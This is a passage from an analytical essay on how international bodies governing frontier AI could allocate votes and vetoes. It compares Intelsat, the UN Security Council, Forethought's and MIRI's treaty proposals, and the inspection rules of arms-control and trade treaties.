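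Under the interim agreements of that year, the United States had about 61 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary majority vote alone. Important decisions therefore needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Western Europe had most of the remaining votes, and the other members had too few to supply the 12.5 points without European support. On some matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, which the other members could just supply. By voting together, the Europeans could delay these decisions, but they couldn't stop them if every other member sided with the United States.

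Under the interim rules, new members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, with existing members' shares shrinking in proportion. The United States would therefore always keep at least 50.5 percent, enough to preserve its veto.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, changed this. They tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites but capped the American share at 40 percent. An important decision could pass with either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three members of the board, regardless of their voting shares. With 40 percent, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three allies to block a decision under the second rule. In the example council, where the United States also has 40 percent, adding the second rule would remove its veto, but a proposal could then pass with only four yes votes, too few to protect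 a rival. The rule would work better in a larger body.

Intelsat shows that a dominant founder may later accept a smaller share. But its founder did so when other countries had become important customers and partners, and a country that lost a vote about satellites did not have to fear for its security.

### Weights based on computing power

A body governing AI could weight votes by computing power, as Intelsat weighted them by use. Each state might get votes in proportion to the advanced AI chips on its territory, or to those its companies own. The two measures would give different results for an American company's data center in the Gulf, for example, and founders would have to choose one.

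Weighting votes by computing power would give governments a reason to declare their chips, because undeclared chips would earn no votes. This would help a body that can't find hidden data centers. A state that expected its rivals to use the declarations as a list of targets might still prefer to hide some chips.

The main disadvantage of weighting votes by computing power is that the states with the most of it are also the most likely applicants. If one member had 70 percent of the world's advanced chips and the quota was 67 percent of votes, it could approve its own projects alone, and its rivals could not block them. A cap on each member's votes, like Intelsat's, would prevent this, but the capped member would have fewer votes than its share of chips would otherwise give it, and might leave.

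If votes were weighted by computing power, an applicant that got permission to build a larger data center would have more votes on its next application. Members might then vote against a harmless project just to stop its owner from gaining votes. Founders could fix the weights for several years at a time, but AI computing capacity grows much faster than national economies, so the weights would go out of date sooner than the IMF's.

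A country with skilled hackers but few chips would also have little say, as Russia does in the example council.

### Forethought's votes for an international AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed proposal so far for weighted votes over AI. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat.

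There would be nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and most of the others are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
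| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A non-member country is in good standing if it does not train frontier models without permission and does not attack members. Countries can vote with the equity they buy, but companies and individuals can't.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree. The United States would therefore need five others, and any four founders could block a major decision even if their combined equity was under 10 percent.

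That second condition appears only in the main text. In the draft treaty in the appendix, a major decision needs only two thirds of the vote share. The difference matters a great deal, because the United States may be able to reach two thirds without anyone's help. The answer depends on who holds the remaining equity and on whether equity without votes counts toward the total:

| Case | US share of the total | What the US needs for two thirds |
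|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23%, and all equity votes | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| Companies hold the 23%, and all equity counts toward the total | 52% | 14.7 of the 25 other points that can vote |
| Companies hold the 23%, and only voting shares count | 67.5% (52 of 77) | Nothing |
| As above, and countries in good standing don't vote either | 77.6% (52 of 67) | Nothing |

The third case seems a natural reading of a rule under which companies hold equity but have no votes. It could also apply from the start, regardless of who buys the equity later, because the project would sell the 23 percent in stages and unsold shares presumably can't vote. During that period the United States would control every decision, major or not, including amendments to the treaty. Restoring the founders' condition to the treaty text would fix this, as would a rule like Intelsat's interim one,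 which required a set number of votes from other members.

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States wouldn't accept it. He wants to encourage China to join later, which is partly why he leaves Taiwan out too. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes, so China couldn't do it even if it bought the entire 23 percent. If every country in good standing voted with it, they would have 33 percent together, still just short of a third. The United States and the other eight founders would have the remaining 67 percent.

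The proposal also includes a body that authorizes AI training. In the main text, members agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty lets a member use more than 10^27 operations to train a model if the organization approves and can verify that the model won't gain the ability to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a hundred times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

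Approving these runs or changing the threshold would need only a simple majority, because neither is on the treaty's list of major decisions. That list includes deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that develops it and amending the treaty. (It also includes enforcing the organization's agreements, which a lawyer might stretch to cover approvals.) The United States could therefore approve an American company's run and refuse a Japanese one, or move the threshold to suit itself, even if every other member voted against it. Anyone who turned the draft into a real treaty would probably want to add both decisions to the list.

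### Why 52 percent

MacAskill's main reason for giving the United States a majority is political feasibility. America leads in AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is one the United States dominates anyway, through its companies or its government. Letting it decide most questions alone would also make decisions faster. He wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions, because he fears that a single country in control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could become a dictatorship. He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

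In the bargaining model, the United States has the strongest outside option, and it gets 52 percent because that is what it takes to keep it in. Its allies have some leverage too. MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, to supply China instead or, in some cases, to attack American data centers. Because this leverage comes mainly from outside the vote, allies that formed a coalition before talks began might get more than 15 percent.

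Countries outside the founding group would get almost no blocking power but substantial compensation. A country in good standing would receive equity, cheap access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. The model allows this kind of bargain, since at s = 0.5 a rival drops its threats in return for concessions worth at least 10, whether or not it has a vote.

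China may not be able to count on receiving the promised benefits. A promise to respect its sovereignty matters most after the project has built AGI, when China would be least able to enforce it. Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, and the United States could make it alone in some of the cases above. This is the commitment problem that Powell described. MacAskill's other safeguards, such as splitting the model's weights among the founders and giving each founder access to kill switches in the data centers, protect the founders but not China.

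The draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members would replace no later than 2045 or five years after the development of AGI, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members also replaced their interim rules, and the United States accepted a smaller share. After AGI, though, the United States could well be in a stronger position than when it signed the treaty, and would have less reason to give anything up.

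### Shares in a company instead of seats on a council

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests leaving AGI to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy shares. He argues that property law and corporate governance are already well established, whereas a new international organization would take years to set up and might be too slow to compete.

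The company could have several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and the last could go to key parties as founder shares. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent of the company per country.

A country's share of the votes could differ from its share of the company. Suppose 90 percent of the shares carry one vote each, 9 percent carry ten and 1 percent carry 1,000. A country that owned 20 percent of the company, all in one-vote shares, would have less than 2 percent of the votes.

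The host government, which Bostrom assumes would be the American one, could still stop a model's development or deployment. Other governments could regulate the company's products only at home. A rival could not block the project. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest would certainly not make America's rivals give up their own AGI efforts, though it might reduce the urgency or scale of those efforts.

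Ownership could still discourage sabotage, because a rival that wrecked the project would destroy its own investment. In the bargaining model at s = 0.5, an attack gains the rival 10 on average. A stake worth 20 would cancel that gain, because a successful attack would wipe out the stake, for an average loss of 10. At s = 0.9, the stake would have to be worth about 38. This assumes that the benefits of the run reach shareholders. If most of the run's value of 100 to the applicant is military advantage, a fifth of the company would be worth far less than 20 to China, and China's loss of security would be as large as before.

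## Vetoes reserved for the great powers

Under weighted voting, a member has a veto only if its share of the votes is large enough. The Charter of the United Nations names the veto holders instead. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council, and any one of them can block a resolution.

### The rule in the Security Council

The Council has five permanent members and ten elected members that serve two-year terms. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the resolution, but its abstention does not count toward the nine votes. Any seven members can also block a resolution by voting no or abstaining, so the elected members have some blocking power if they act together. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda,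 also need nine votes but are exempt from the veto.

By April 7, 2026, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. The count omits two vetoes from private meetings because no official record identifies the members that cast them. Sixty of the vetoes blocked applications to join the UN. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1990.

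Vetoes are more common when the great powers are on bad terms. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) records 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. These figures leave out drafts that sponsors never put to a vote because they expected a veto. An AI body with the same rule would probably approve the fewest projects in periods of tension, when governments have the most reason to fear each other's projects.

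### Why the great powers insisted

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block action. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drafted the UN Charter, the great powers wanted to keep that right for themselves. Some other states objected that this violated sovereign equality and would lock in the 1945 ranking of powers. US Senator Tom Connally told the objectors they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and then he tore up his copy of the draft.

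The conference's four sponsors, China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, explained the veto in a joint statement. They said nobody could expect the permanent members "to assume the obligation to act in so serious a matter" because of a decision they had not agreed to. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it depends on the strongest members for military force. The veto was also meant to keep the great powers committed to the new organization, since the League had suffered from the absence of the United States. Security Council Report adds that the veto let them restrain each other from overreaching, which could prevent conflict between them.

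The sponsors' argument applies only partly to AI projects, because approving an American training run would not oblige China to enforce anything. It applies better to decisions to punish a state for breaking the rules, because the strongest members would have to carry out the punishment.

### Two ways around a veto

The General Assembly created the first way around the veto in 1950, during the Korean War, when Soviet vetoes were preventing the Security Council from acting. Its Uniting for Peace resolution allows the Assembly to meet at short notice when a veto has blocked the Council, and to recommend measures, including the use of force.

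The UN General Assembly first met in emergency session during the Suez crisis of 1956, after vetoes blocked the Security Council. Britain and France, which were about to attack Egypt, vetoed a resolution calling on Israel to withdraw its forces from Egyptian territory. The Council then called an emergency session of the Assembly. Britain and France voted against this too, but couldn't veto it because it was a procedural decision. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and set up a peacekeeping force. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more to end the invasion than the Assembly's vote.

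Recommendations are not binding. If a majority of an AI body could recommend a project that China had vetoed, the applicant would gain some legitimacy, but China would not have committed to anything.

The second way is to act without authorization. In 1999, NATO governments wanted to stop Yugoslav attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. They expected Russia and China to veto any resolution authorizing force, so they never put one to a vote, and NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. Two days into the campaign, only three of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution Russia had proposed demanding an end to the bombing. In June, after Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo, the Council authorized an international presence there by 14 votes, with China abstaining. As in Voeten's model, the ability to act alone brought the United States and its allies an agreement that Russia and China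 would not have offered at the start.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto on punishment

An early attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control ran into a dispute over whether a great power could veto its own punishment. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control all potentially dangerous uses of atomic energy, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Baruch insisted that states breaking the rules face certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to protect itself with a veto.

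The Soviet Union refused to weaken the veto. Most members of the Security Council were then friendly to the United States, so without a veto a hostile majority could have overruled the Soviet Union. On December 30, the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan stalled because it needed Soviet agreement to take effect.

Dean Acheson, whose State Department committee had prepared the proposals Baruch built on, thought the demand was a mistake. If a great power seized the atomic plants on its territory, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, regardless of the voting rule.

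An AI body could let great powers veto approvals but not penalties, which would reassure a rival without allowing it to cheat. The Soviet reaction suggests that a rival expecting to be outvoted would reject this. A state can lose much more from a penalty than from another state's project, particularly if the majority decides what counts as a violation.

### Voting no without vetoing

Members of an AI body would have to judge both whether a project is safe and whether it threatens them. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) compares two rules for combining such judgments when every member has a veto. Unanimity lets a member only agree or block. The alternative lets members vote yes, vote no or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes.

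The model has two kinds of member, and each member knows only its own kind. Some oppose the proposal whatever its merits, like a rival that would fear an American project even if it were perfectly safe. The others want to approve good proposals and reject bad ones, but each has only one piece of evidence, which may be wrong.

In the simplest example, a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, each of three members has evidence that is right two thirds of the time, and nobody opposes the proposal on principle. Under the alternative rule, the members vote according to their evidence, and the majority is right 74 percent of the time.

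Under unanimity, a member with unfavorable evidence has to consider when its vote matters. It matters only if both of the others vote yes, and in that case they have probably seen favorable evidence. It therefore has a reason to distrust its own, and in equilibrium it votes yes about 32 percent of the time anyway. The others can no longer take a yes vote at face value, and the group is right only 65 percent of the time. (The accepted manuscript gives about 88 percent for unanimity, which seems to be 65 as a share of 74.)

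The same calculation for seven members, the size of the example council, shows a wider gap:

| Members and rule | Refuses a good project | Approves a bad project | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity | 54% | 16% | 65% |
| Three, majority with vetoes | 26% | 26% | 74% |
| Seven, unanimity | 52% | 22% | 63% |
| Seven, majority with vetoes | 17% | 17% | 83% |

A seven-member body approves more bad projects under unanimity than under the alternative rule, although unanimity looks more cautious. Under unanimity, it also rejects about half of the good ones. Consensus does no better in this model, because silence has the same effect as a yes vote.

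Bouton and colleagues proved that no member does worse under the alternative rule, even after learning which kind of member it is and seeing its evidence. A member that opposes the proposal on principle can still stop it, and the others can express doubts without blocking it. The team's laboratory experiments also strongly supported the rule.

Permanent members of the Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution, a rule that developed through practice. The Charter requires their "concurring votes", which seems to mean that all five have to vote yes. In 1946, U.S. Senator Tom Connally complained that a great power with reservations had to either vote for a measure it did not entirely approve of or block it. From 1946 to 1997, more than 28 percent of the Council's resolutions passed without yes votes from all five. In 1973, one passed without a yes vote from any permanent member.

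The result has limits for an AI body. If a single credible warning should be enough to stop a project, both rules work equally well, because anyone with a warning ought to veto. Some governments would take that view of a training run that might cause a catastrophe. The advantage could also disappear if members shared their evidence honestly before voting. Bouton and colleagues doubt that governments do this, noting that intelligence about preparations for the 1994 genocide in Rwanda did not reach the Security Council when it made key decisions. Governments would be at least as secretive about what their spies learned about a foreign data center.

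Another limit is that members in the model veto proposals only because they oppose them, never to get something in return, such as a trade concession. A rival's veto also stops a project under both rules, so the better rule helps only with applications that no rival is determined to stop.

### MIRI's agreement between two great powers

In November 2025, two months after MIRI's draft treaty with a council of fifteen, MIRI researchers proposed a much smaller council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of only the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so either state could block a change. Either could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day.

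The rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Operations used in training | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | None |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception and neither state vetoes it |

A run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The ban starts slightly below the amount of computation used to train some strong models of that year, such as DeepSeek-V3. A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The technical body could exempt the same kinds of activity as under the earlier draft treaty.

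The inspectors have to be at the training site, and either side can withhold approval or demand changes. This is stricter than consensus, because one inspector's silence stops the run. The article on training sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing. A Japanese company that wanted to train a mid-sized model in Osaka would need both inspectors' signatures, although Japan has no vote. Japan could take the dispute to the Executive Council, but the state whose inspector had refused could block any decision there.

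The director-general could also make emergency changes to the thresholds, the size of chip cluster the agreement covers, and the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change would take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either state could end it by refusing approval.

A lapse would matter less at the upper threshold than at the lower one. If the director-general cut the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 and China let the change lapse, American inspectors could still refuse every run between the two levels. But if the director-general cut the lower threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 and that change lapsed, nobody would have to approve runs between those two levels.

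The draft leaves two questions about emergency changes for negotiators to settle. The director-general might reissue a change as soon as it lapses after 30 days, which would make the temporary power permanent. And since each state can veto the technical body's decisions, one of them might claim the right to cancel an emergency change early.

The same general veto could weaken stop orders. The technical body may pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but the draft, read literally, would let the United States overturn a pause on an American project. Either state could then prevent a run from starting and keep its own run going.

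The draft avoids the 1946 quarrel over vetoes by allowing some punishment without a vote. The Executive Council needs consensus to find that a state has broken the rules, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. But any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take its own "Protective Actions," which no other state can veto. These include cyberattacks and military strikes, normally only as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against measured ones. The disadvantage is that each government decides for itself whether a foreign project deserves an attack, as it would without an authorizing body.

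Short-notice inspections of suspicious sites also need consensus, so China could block an inspection on its own territory. The "consensus minus one" rule used for reviews under the Anti-Bribery Convention would not help, because in a council of two it would leave the accuser to decide alone. Scher and colleagues rely instead on intelligence agencies. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both.

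### Why MIRI gave up majority voting

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for a small council. It would reflect the fact that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and the agreement would be easier to adapt if fewer members had to consent. Under the September draft, the elected members could have outvoted both states on the threshold that limits those states' own companies. Under the new design, each state would accept limits that only the two of them can change.

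Dropping the majority rule also fits a change in who verifies compliance. If American and Chinese intelligence agencies do this themselves, both states will want to act on their findings without persuading thirteen others. The two states would also pay for the agreement, since Executive Council members fund its budget.

Either the United States or China can block a change to the threshold in the two-member council, whereas no single state could do so in September's council. The two-member council would be quicker only when both governments agreed.

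MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* keeps the consensus rule, the two inspectors and the 30-day limit, but says the council would "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of the United States and China. The November text said that other states with significant power or leverage might join. The *Summary* also suggests that the council could act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes. That might work for a dispute between Japan and Britain, but in one between the United States and China, the two parties would also be the arbitrators.

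### States without a vote

Russia, Israel, Britain and other countries with skilled hackers would have no vote under this design. The council could invite selected states to take part in its debates, but only the United States and China would decide.

Russia's lack of a veto may matter little while the ban holds, because Russia has no strong reason to attack a run of 10^23 operations, far smaller than the largest runs of 2025. The danger would come if the United States and China agreed to relax the ban for themselves. Amendments take effect once those two agree, and the other parties can only make recommendations. Russia could then face a superintelligence project that both veto holders supported. The right to take protective actions would not apply, because an approved project would not violate the agreement.

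A state that objected could withdraw with 12 months' notice. But it would have to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of its territory or destroy them, and it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. With so much to lose by leaving, a state without a vote would probably stay and resent the arrangement, or never join.

Scher and colleagues reply that the two leading AI powers could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could use sanctions where that failed. They also deliberately leave negotiators to decide who joins the council. The council could therefore grow, but only with the consent of both founders, so the United States could keep Russia out indefinitely.

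### A ban that two states must agree to lift

The draft has no end date, and lifting the ban requires both states to agree. Suppose each government had an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to end the ban in any year. The chance that both wanted to end it in the same year would be 1 percent, so the ban would last 100 years on average. If either could end it alone, it would last about five years. The two governments' views would not be independent, because strong evidence that superintelligence could be built safely might persuade both. But a state that expected to lose the race afterward would have a reason to doubt the evidence.

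Scher and colleagues regard this resistance to change as an advantage because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. They suggest that lifting the limits should require several years of success in research on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power.

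The proposal's reply to the objection that decades are too long is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the agreement should allow for a long halt even if leaders later decide that a short one is enough. This explains why the ban should be able to last. The proposal is less convincing on how the ban would end, because the conditions for ending it are only suggestions and either state could deny that they had been met.

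Either state could also stop the ban from getting stricter, which might be the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations in five years would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. To keep the limit equally strict, the director-general would have to lower it every year without either state objecting. The main remedy Scher and colleagues propose is a ban on research into better algorithms, which would slow this progress if it worked. The inspectors could also refuse individual runs below the limit. Neither measure would help much with runs too small to need approval.

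The agreement might fail. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that someone builds superintelligence in secret against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

### Who should hold a veto

The bargaining model suggests giving vetoes to states that could stop a project by force, while the argument of 1945 suggests giving them to states that would have to enforce decisions. Both criteria favor the United States and China. They give different results for countries such as Russia, which might be very good at sabotage but would contribute little to controlling the chip supply.

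A list of named veto holders also goes out of date. The UN Charter still gives Britain and France the vetoes they received in 1945, and removing them would require an amendment ratified by all five permanent members. An AI body that gave vetoes to the two leading states of 2026 would have the same problem if a third state overtook them. Giving a veto to any state with a set share of the world's AI chips would keep the list current but, like weighting votes by computing power, would reward states for building more data centers.

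A veto could also cover only some decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project could get most of its benefits by giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. A similar compromise for a ban would let Russia vote on lifting it and leave approval of smaller runs to the inspectors.

China's record in the Security Council suggests that a state might hesitate to use a veto alone. From 2007 to the end of 2025, China cast 15 vetoes, all together with Russia, and it often abstained when Russia vetoed by itself. If Russia had no veto in an AI body, China would take all the blame for blocking an American project. This might make China more selective, although it would probably still block a project it saw as a threat to its security.

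### Stability or leverage for the lagging state

A lagging state's veto might prevent sabotage, or it might let that state demand concessions from the leader. In the bargaining model, which one happens depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. The leader's willingness to accept mutual vetoes also depends on how often it expects to be the one seeking authorization.

Suppose the United States and China each have a veto, and every project has the same payoffs as the run in the bargaining model. Without an authorizing body, and with an even chance that sabotage succeeds, the applicant's expected payoff is 40 and the rival's is −50. A state that expects to be the applicant half the time therefore averages −5 per project. It would be better off with mutual vetoes even if no project were ever approved, since both states would then get zero.

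A state that expects to be the applicant more often has less to gain. Let f be the share of projects that belong to it. Its average outside the body is 90f − 50, which is above zero once f exceeds 56 percent. If the two states always reached a deal and split the gain evenly, each would get 20 per project, and the leader would accept as long as f was below 78 percent. The results for other chances of successful sabotage, assuming that both states are equally good at it, are:

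| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Largest f at which a state accepts, if no project is ever approved | Largest f at which it accepts, if they always make a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 78% |
| 90% | Any | Any |

When sabotage rarely succeeds, mutual vetoes benefit only a state that expects to be the applicant less than half the time. The leading state would lose by accepting them, so the lagging state's veto only gives it leverage. When sabotage usually succeeds, both states gain, however far behind one of them is. At intermediate success rates, mutual vetoes bring stability if the race is fairly close.

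Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a lead that short, the United States might accept a Chinese veto because it could soon need one of its own. An American government that believed it was about to pull far ahead would refuse. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up America's technological lead.

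The calculation assumes that a blocked project leaves both states where they were. If China could keep improving its models while it blocked American ones, each veto would help it catch up, giving it a reason to block even harmless projects. In MIRI's design, the ban and the inspectors apply equally to both states, which removes most of this incentive as long as verification works. The incentive would be stronger under an authorizing body that allowed frontier training.

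### The example council with two vetoes

Suppose the United States and China have vetoes in the example council, and approval needs four of the seven votes. The American project gets four votes but fails because China votes against it. Russia's opposition would not have been enough to stop it.

If China abstained, the project would pass with the same four votes. The United States would only need to persuade China not to object, while under consensus it would have to persuade Russia too. But if the founders copied the Security Council's 60 percent quota, approval would take five of the seven votes, and a Chinese abstention would not be enough unless India voted yes.

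In MIRI's design, Japan, Britain, India, Russia and the European Union would have no votes. Whether a Chinese abstention would be enough depends on who is deciding:

| China's position | Four of seven votes, with two vetoes | MIRI's Executive Council | MIRI's inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Abstains or stays silent | Passes | Passes, if consensus means that nobody objects | Fails |
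| Agrees | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A Chinese project would face the same veto from the United States.

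## What happens to an application when the vote fails

Under most of the rules compared so far, an application fails unless enough members approve it. A treaty can instead let an application succeed unless enough members reject it, and a high quota then protects the applicant rather than its rivals. Two arms control treaties use opposite defaults for deciding whether to send inspectors to a state suspected of cheating.

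### Two votes on an inspection

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because the United States, China and several other states that must ratify it have not done so. A member that suspected another of a secret test could request an inspection, and an Executive Council of 51 members would have 96 hours to decide. Without at least 30 yes votes, preparations for the inspection would stop and the request would lapse. Any 22 members could therefore block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The accuser and the accused could join the debate but not vote, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force. If both sat on the council, 20 of the other members could block the inspection.

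The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the opposite default. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the whole Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they may do only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and any 11 members can let it proceed by not voting against it. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote, but the threshold stays at 31, so if both are on the council, nine other members are enough.

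Suppose about 40 percent of each council wants an inspection and everyone else opposes it. The test-ban treaty requires 30 votes to approve an inspection, so the 20 members in favor could not authorize one. Under the chemical convention, the inspection would go ahead because only 25 members would vote to stop it, and 31 are needed.

Negotiators call a rule a green light if a request needs a vote of approval to proceed, and a red light if the request proceeds unless a vote stops it. China wanted the test-ban treaty to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, but settled with the United States on 30 in August 1996.

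The test-ban treaty changes the default once inspectors are on the ground:

| Decision | If the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | It doesn't start | 30 of 51 |
| Continue after the first progress report | It continues | 26 |
| Allow drilling | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | It ends | 26 |
| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | It ends | 34 |

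The accused state gets the most protection before foreign inspectors enter its territory. After that, the inspectors' judgment counts for more. For example, if they recommend ending the inspection, it would continue only if two thirds of the council voted to continue it.

A red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, doesn't guarantee that inspections happen. Governments have accused one another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. A government that requests an inspection that finds nothing looks foolish or malicious, and if the council decides that the government abused its right, it can consider making it pay for the inspection. The test-ban treaty would also let the council suspend an abuser's right to request inspections.

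A red-light rule, under which inspections go ahead unless members vote to stop them, seems sensible for an AI body. An unnecessary search of a data center takes up some staff time and may expose trade secrets, while a blocked search could let a secret training run continue. MIRI's agreement between two great powers instead requires consensus for short-notice inspections, the strictest possible green-light rule.

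### Why the default matters more at high quotas

If a project is approved by default when the vote fails, stopping it takes a full quota of members. If it is refused by default, a blocking minority is enough to stop it. The two numbers are equal only when the quota is a bare majority of an odd number of members.

The earlier estimates of b, the chance that the American project fails, assumed that the four members in the middle each withhold their votes 15 percent of the time. Suppose, generously to China, that a member that would withhold a yes vote under one default would vote to reject under the other. The estimates for the two defaults are then:

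| Quota | Refused by default: members needed to stop it | b | Approved by default: members needed to stop it | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 11% | 4 | 11% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 48% | 5 | 1% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 100% | 6 | Under 0.1% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 100% | 7 | 0% |

The default makes no difference at a quota of four, but at five it changes China's blocking power from nearly 50 percent to almost zero. No quota in the approval column gives China the 12.5 percent it needs in the bargaining model at s = 0.5.

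### Reversed consensus in trade disputes

The rule in the last row of the table, where a project goes ahead unless everyone objects, is called *reversed consensus* or negative consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses it for disputes. Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, an expert panel's ruling on a complaint took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995, members have adopted a panel's ruling unless they all agree not to, which would require the winner's agreement too. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorizing retaliation against a government that ignores a ruling.

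Losers could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges serving four-year terms. Appointing a judge still required ordinary consensus, so any member government could block it. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their mandate and missing deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked all appointments. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, too few to hear an appeal, which requires three.

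World Trade Organization members can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. A government that loses a case can therefore block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges, which restores much of the veto that reversed consensus had removed. The European Union and some other members set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, but it binds only governments that join it.

An AI body with approval by default would have the same weak point. A rival that couldn't gather the votes to reject a project could refuse to appoint or fund the experts who assess projects. The founders could prevent vacancies by keeping experts in office until the members agree on successors, but a government that liked the current experts would then have a reason never to agree.

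### The Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups it links to al-Qaida and, since 2015, the Islamic State. Governments must freeze their assets and stop them from traveling. A committee of all 15 Council members adds names by consensus. Removing a name originally required consensus too, so one government could keep a person on the list indefinitely. In 2008, the EU's highest court ruled against the EU's freezing of the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, partly because he had no way to answer the evidence against him.

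In response to pressure of this kind, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal, and in 2011 it changed the default. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A member that can't persuade the others can still refer the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. In the first decade, the committee never overruled a recommendation to remove a name.

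The rule works well for this purpose partly because the committee can correct a mistake by putting someone who turns out to be dangerous back on the list. The rule also protects individuals who have no vote and little influence, whereas an applicant for a frontier AI project would probably be one of the strongest members.

This system also depends on one office. The post of Ombudsperson was empty for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, which delayed requests.

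### How the International Seabed Authority approves a project

The closest match to approval by default for AI is the procedure of the International Seabed Authority, a 172-member body that decides who may explore and mine the ocean floor outside national waters. The *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which revised the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, sets out that procedure.

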